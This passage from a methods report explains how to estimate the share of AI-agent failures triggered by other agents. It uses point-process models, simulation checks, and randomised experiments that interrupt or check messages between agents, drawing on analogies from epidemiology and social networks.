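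The data may not show which model is right. *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes* (2025) explains that outside shocks are hardest to tell from self-excitation when they come so often that their clusters overlap. *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (2024) finds that a goodness-of-fit test can separate a Hawkes process from independent events only if the triggering is strong enough. If models B and D fit about equally well, the company should report the share estimated by each.

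### Check that the method recovers a known share

Before trusting any of these estimates, the analyst should simulate logs with a known triggered share and process them the same way as the real logs. The simulations should match the real fleet's size, contacts and working hours, and reproduce the logger's faults, such as late uploads and gaps during outages. The biases described earlier should then appear as a difference between the known share and the estimate.

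Suppose the method returns 12%, 29%, 45% and 62% on simulated logs whose true shares are 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%. An estimate of 45% from the real log suggests a true share of 40%. Some of the simulations should also break the model's assumptions, which the tests on synthetic earthquakes did not do. If simulated logs with hidden disturbances and a true share of 10% also give an estimate of 45%, the failure times are compatible with a true share anywhere from 10% to 40%.

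### Compare with traced failures and report a range

A sample of traced failures can narrow that range. The company picks 100 failures at random and reruns each one with the suspected earlier failure corrected, as described for the research and coding agents. If 30 of the 100 depend on an earlier failure, the 95% interval for the share is about 22% to 40%, which rules out the lowest values.

Reruns are expensive, and hospital researchers have a cheaper method. *Contribution of nosocomial transmission to Klebsiella pneumoniae neonatal sepsis* groups infected newborns into clusters using the bacteria's genomes and the dates of infection. It leaves out the first case in each cluster and divides the rest by the total number of cases. The result is probably too low, because the first baby in a cluster may also have caught the infection on the ward. If 60 of a company's 100 agent failures fell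 into 15 traced chains, the same calculation would give (60 − 15)/100 = 45%. That figure could easily be too high, because a message between two failing agents doesn't prove that one failure caused the other.

The report should then give a range and the assumptions behind it. For example, it might state that between 22% and 40% of failures of medium severity or above were triggered within a day, excluding errors that agents fixed without logging. If there are enough failures, separate figures for different times of day are worth adding. Wehrli and colleagues found that the branching ratio in the markets they studied changed over the day and appeared higher when automated trading dominated.

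### Interrupting links at random

All of these methods still have to work out after the fact whether one failure triggered another or both had a common cause. The strongest design avoids this problem by randomly interrupting some links between agents and comparing failure rates with and without the interruption. Because the links are chosen at random, common causes can't influence which ones are interrupted.

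Facebook ran a large experiment of this kind to separate friends' influence on one another from their similar tastes. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012) describes how Facebook randomly chose pairs of a user and a web page, and hid from each user any story about a friend sharing the paired page. Facebook also recorded the hidden stories, so the researchers could compare people who saw a story with people who would have seen it had it not been hidden. A company should log the messages it interrupts so that it can make the same kind of comparison.

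Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used the experiment to measure the error in estimates from ordinary records. Without adjustment, those estimates overstated friends' influence by 320%. Adjusting for demographic information hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

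That is more encouraging than you might expect from Shalizi and Thomas's proof. A company with detailed histories of its agents could get quite close to an experiment's result without running one. But Eckles and Bakshy caution against relying on this for rare or new behaviours. Agent failures are often rare, and an agent with a new model has little relevant history.

### Direct and removable shares

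An experiment on links doesn't measure quite the same thing as the cross-agent share. In the earlier example with two groups, the background rates were 6 and 2 failures a day and the branching matrix was [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]]. If the company cuts every link between the groups, the two entries off the diagonal become zero and the rates satisfy

Λ₁ = 6 + 0.2Λ₁

Λ₂ = 2 + 0.1Λ₂

which gives 7.5 and 2.22 failures a day:

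| Failures per day | Links intact | Links cut |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 8 | 8 |
| Directly triggered by the other group | 6 | 0 |
| Directly triggered by the same group | 2.67 | 1.72 |
| Total | 16.67 | 9.72 |

Cutting the link between the groups lowers the total by 42%, although the other group directly triggered only 36% of failures. The difference comes from failures that the other group triggered indirectly. For example, a failure in group 1 may trigger one in group 2, which triggers a second in group 2. The second failure isn't part of the 36% because its parent is in its own group, but cutting the link prevents both. About 0.94 failures a day are of this indirect kind.

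Another group's failure set off 36% of the failures, which is the *direct share*. The company would prevent 42% of failures by cutting the links, which is the *removable share*. The spectral radius separately measures how quickly chains of failures die out, with a lower value meaning they die out faster. Cutting the links lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, a fall of 60%.

Epidemiologists find the same differences. *Estimating the epidemic consequences of HIV prevention gaps among key populations* (Mishra, Silhol and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model of Yaoundé, Cameroon, in which female sex workers acquired 4% of new HIV infections in 2019. Halting both acquisition and transmission among them would have prevented 12% of all infections over one year and 16% over ten. The share was larger over ten years because the prevented infections would have led to others later. If errors spread slowly between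 agents, a short experiment will also underestimate how many errors cutting the links between them would prevent.

Removable shares for different links also can't be added together. Cutting only the links from group 1 to group 2 would remove 37% of failures, and cutting only those in the other direction would remove 22%. These sum to 58% before rounding, but cutting both would remove only 42%, because a failure whose chain crossed in both directions would be prevented by either cut and so is counted in both shares. Mishra and colleagues note that such shares can total more than 100%. The direct shares can be added, with 24% and 12% making 36% in total.

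The company can predict the removable share before the experiment begins. *Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes* (2021) simulates how a particular recorded history would have differed if triggering had been weaker or stronger, including which knock-on events would have vanished or appeared. If the fitted model predicts a fall of 42% and a well-run experiment finds 15%, the model's estimate of triggering probably includes the effects of common causes.

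### When effects leak between the groups

The usual way to run an experiment is to treat a random half of the agents and compare them with the rest. This works badly if failures spread between the two halves, a problem statisticians call interference.

Suppose each agent in a large fleet has one background failure a month, and each failure triggers 0.5 others, spread evenly over the fleet. Agents then fail twice a month with all links intact and once a month with all links cut, so cutting every link reduces failures by 50%. Suppose the company instead cuts the incoming links of a random half of the agents. These treated agents fail once a month, but failures among the untreated agents also fall, to 1.67 a month, because half of the agents they read from are treated and fail less often. Comparing the two groups therefore shows a reduction of only 40%. Treating 2% of the agents would bring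 the measured reduction to 49.5%, but would leave far fewer treated agents to observe.

In *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover*, Kresin, Clark and colleagues (2026) therefore define effects by comparing whole patterns of treatment, such as cutting every link versus cutting none. They also warn against adjusting for earlier outcomes within the experiment. Controlling for yesterday's failures, for example, would remove part of the benefit of cutting the links from the estimate, because that benefit includes having fewer failures yesterday.

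Randomising whole clusters of agents is the simplest remedy. It works if effects spread only within clusters, an assumption known as partial interference. Many companies have natural clusters, such as a separate team of agents for each customer. If the clusters still share a tool or a file, *Randomization inference with general interference and censoring* (2018) offers a way to analyse the results that allows for effects spreading between clusters. The analyst proposes a pattern of spread and tests it by comparing the actual result with those that other random assignments would have given if the pattern were true. The paper applies this method to a cholera vaccine trial with 73,000 women and children in Bangladesh.

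Some fleets are too interconnected to divide. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, faced this problem on a social network, where people who receive a shared video may share it again. They randomise individual users and correct for later rounds of sharing. Translated to agents, the number of triggered failures per agent is

D/(1 − q)

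where D is the number of failures directly triggered by an agent's background failures, and q is the average number directly triggered by each triggered failure.

In the fleet above, D and q are both 0.5, which gives one triggered failure per agent each month. Suppose the company checks the outgoing messages of a random half of the agents, and the checks halve both numbers. With the checked agents' numbers, the formula gives 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, so checking every agent would prevent 0.67 failures per agent each month. Counting the failures that each agent directly triggers during the experiment gives 0.8 for the unchecked half and 0.4 for the checked half, a difference of only 0.4.

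Cheng and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated network of 50,000 users with an average of 50 contacts each. Its estimates were nearly unbiased, even though the users differed in ways the theory doesn't allow for, and had less error than cluster randomisation. In a real test of a redesigned sharing interface, the simple comparison showed an increase of 0.293%, which was not statistically significant, while the corrected estimate was 0.548% and significant. The true effect in the real test is unknown, so the simulations are better evidence of the formula's accuracy.

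The method is harder to use on agents because a company has to work out the parent of each failure, whereas a social network records who shared each video with whom. The company can still copy another check from Cheng and colleagues by splitting its fleet at random, treating both halves identically and confirming that the analysis finds no difference. They ran this check 200 times with real data, and the p-values were spread almost evenly, as expected when there is no effect.

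### When the interruption causes failures

Agents need one another's messages, so an interrupted link can itself cause failures. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed or altered messages in teams of agents working on 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 runs that received a fault, 80% failed. Teams with a second route for the same evidence still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for teams without one.

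In the two-group example, suppose that cutting the links also causes five failures a day from missing information, including any that those failures trigger. The total then falls from 16.67 to 14.72, or by 12%, and the company might conclude that little triggering passes between the groups. The loss of helpful corrections hides triggering in the same way. The 12% is the right figure for deciding whether to cut the links, but it is a poor measure of how many failures were triggered.

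Shortening messages is even riskier than dropping them. Zhou and colleagues found that 76% of the failures after a partial message gave no immediate warning, whereas all the failures after a missing final handover of evidence gave one. A company that shortened messages would have trouble telling the failures it had caused from ordinary ones.

A better experiment leaves the links in place and removes the errors. The company holds a random selection of messages for a fixed time, then checks half of them and corrects any mistakes before release. The other half go out unchanged after the same delay. Useful information and corrections still arrive, so any difference in later failures comes from the errors that the checker fixed. An automatic filter built by Xie and colleagues could serve as a starting point. It works on messages without changing who communicates with whom, and it stopped planted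 errors from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. If the checker misses some errors, the measured effect will be too small.

Both halves need the same delay because even a short delay can matter. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average. Some of the increase may also be ordinary variation between runs.

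**Changes in behaviour** are another problem if the company cuts links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that the effect of changing a network depends on whether each agent's total communication is fixed. Suppose the agents in the two-group example redirect all their blocked messages to their own group, and the redirected messages spread failures as readily as before. The diagonal entries become 0.6 and 0.4, and the total rises to 18.33 failures a day, 10% more than with the links intact. The company should therefore compare how many messages the treated and untreated agents send, and to whom.

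*The population attributable fraction of cases due to gatherings and groups* (Brooks-Pollock, Read and colleagues, 2021) estimated that preventing groups of 50 or more people would lower the reproduction number of COVID-19 by 5.4%, although such groups made up only 0.5% of reported contacts. This estimate has the same gap, because it does not account for what people would do instead if their events were cancelled.

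An accidental shutdown may be a poor natural experiment because the agents that return may differ from the ones that left. Li found that 75% of the agents with regular posting times never reappeared in the data after Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown, so a comparison of activity before and after would largely compare different agents.

### How long the experiment has to run

Triggering makes failure counts more variable, so the experiment needs more data than a standard calculation indicates. The variance of a count over a long period is about 1/(1 − n)² times its mean, or 4 times at n = 0.5, according to the relation behind Hardiman and Bouchaud's shortcut.

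Suppose a company has two separate fleets that each average 12 failures a day, with n = 0.5, and treats one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

7.85 × F × (Λ₀ + Λ₁)/(Λ₀ − Λ₁)²

days, where F is the variance factor, and Λ₀ and Λ₁ are the daily failure rates without and with the treatment:

| Fall in failures | Days if failures were independent | Days at n = 0.5 |
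|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7 | 26 |
| 20% | 29 | 118 |
| 10% | 124 | 497 |

A company that planned for 29 days would probably miss a real fall of 20%. The figures in the last column are slightly too high, because a treatment that reduces triggering also makes the treated fleet's counts less variable. Allowing for this lowers the 118 days to about 99. At n = 0.9 the factor is 100, and the same 20% fall could take about eight years to detect.

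With ten separate fleets in each arm, the wait falls from 118 days to about 12, provided that failures spread within hours and the fleets are otherwise similar. If the fleets differ in their usual failure rates, the company should compare each one with its own earlier record. It should also run both arms at the same time, so that a provider's outage affects both.

Measuring only direct effects takes much less data, because the analyst looks at whether the receiving agent fails on its next task and ignores later generations. If receivers fail 10% of the time after an unchecked message and 8% after a checked one, about 3,200 messages in each arm would be enough to detect the difference, and a busy fleet might send that many in a day. Messages within one task are not independent, so the analyst should resample whole tasks when calculating the confidence interval, as Zhou and colleagues did.
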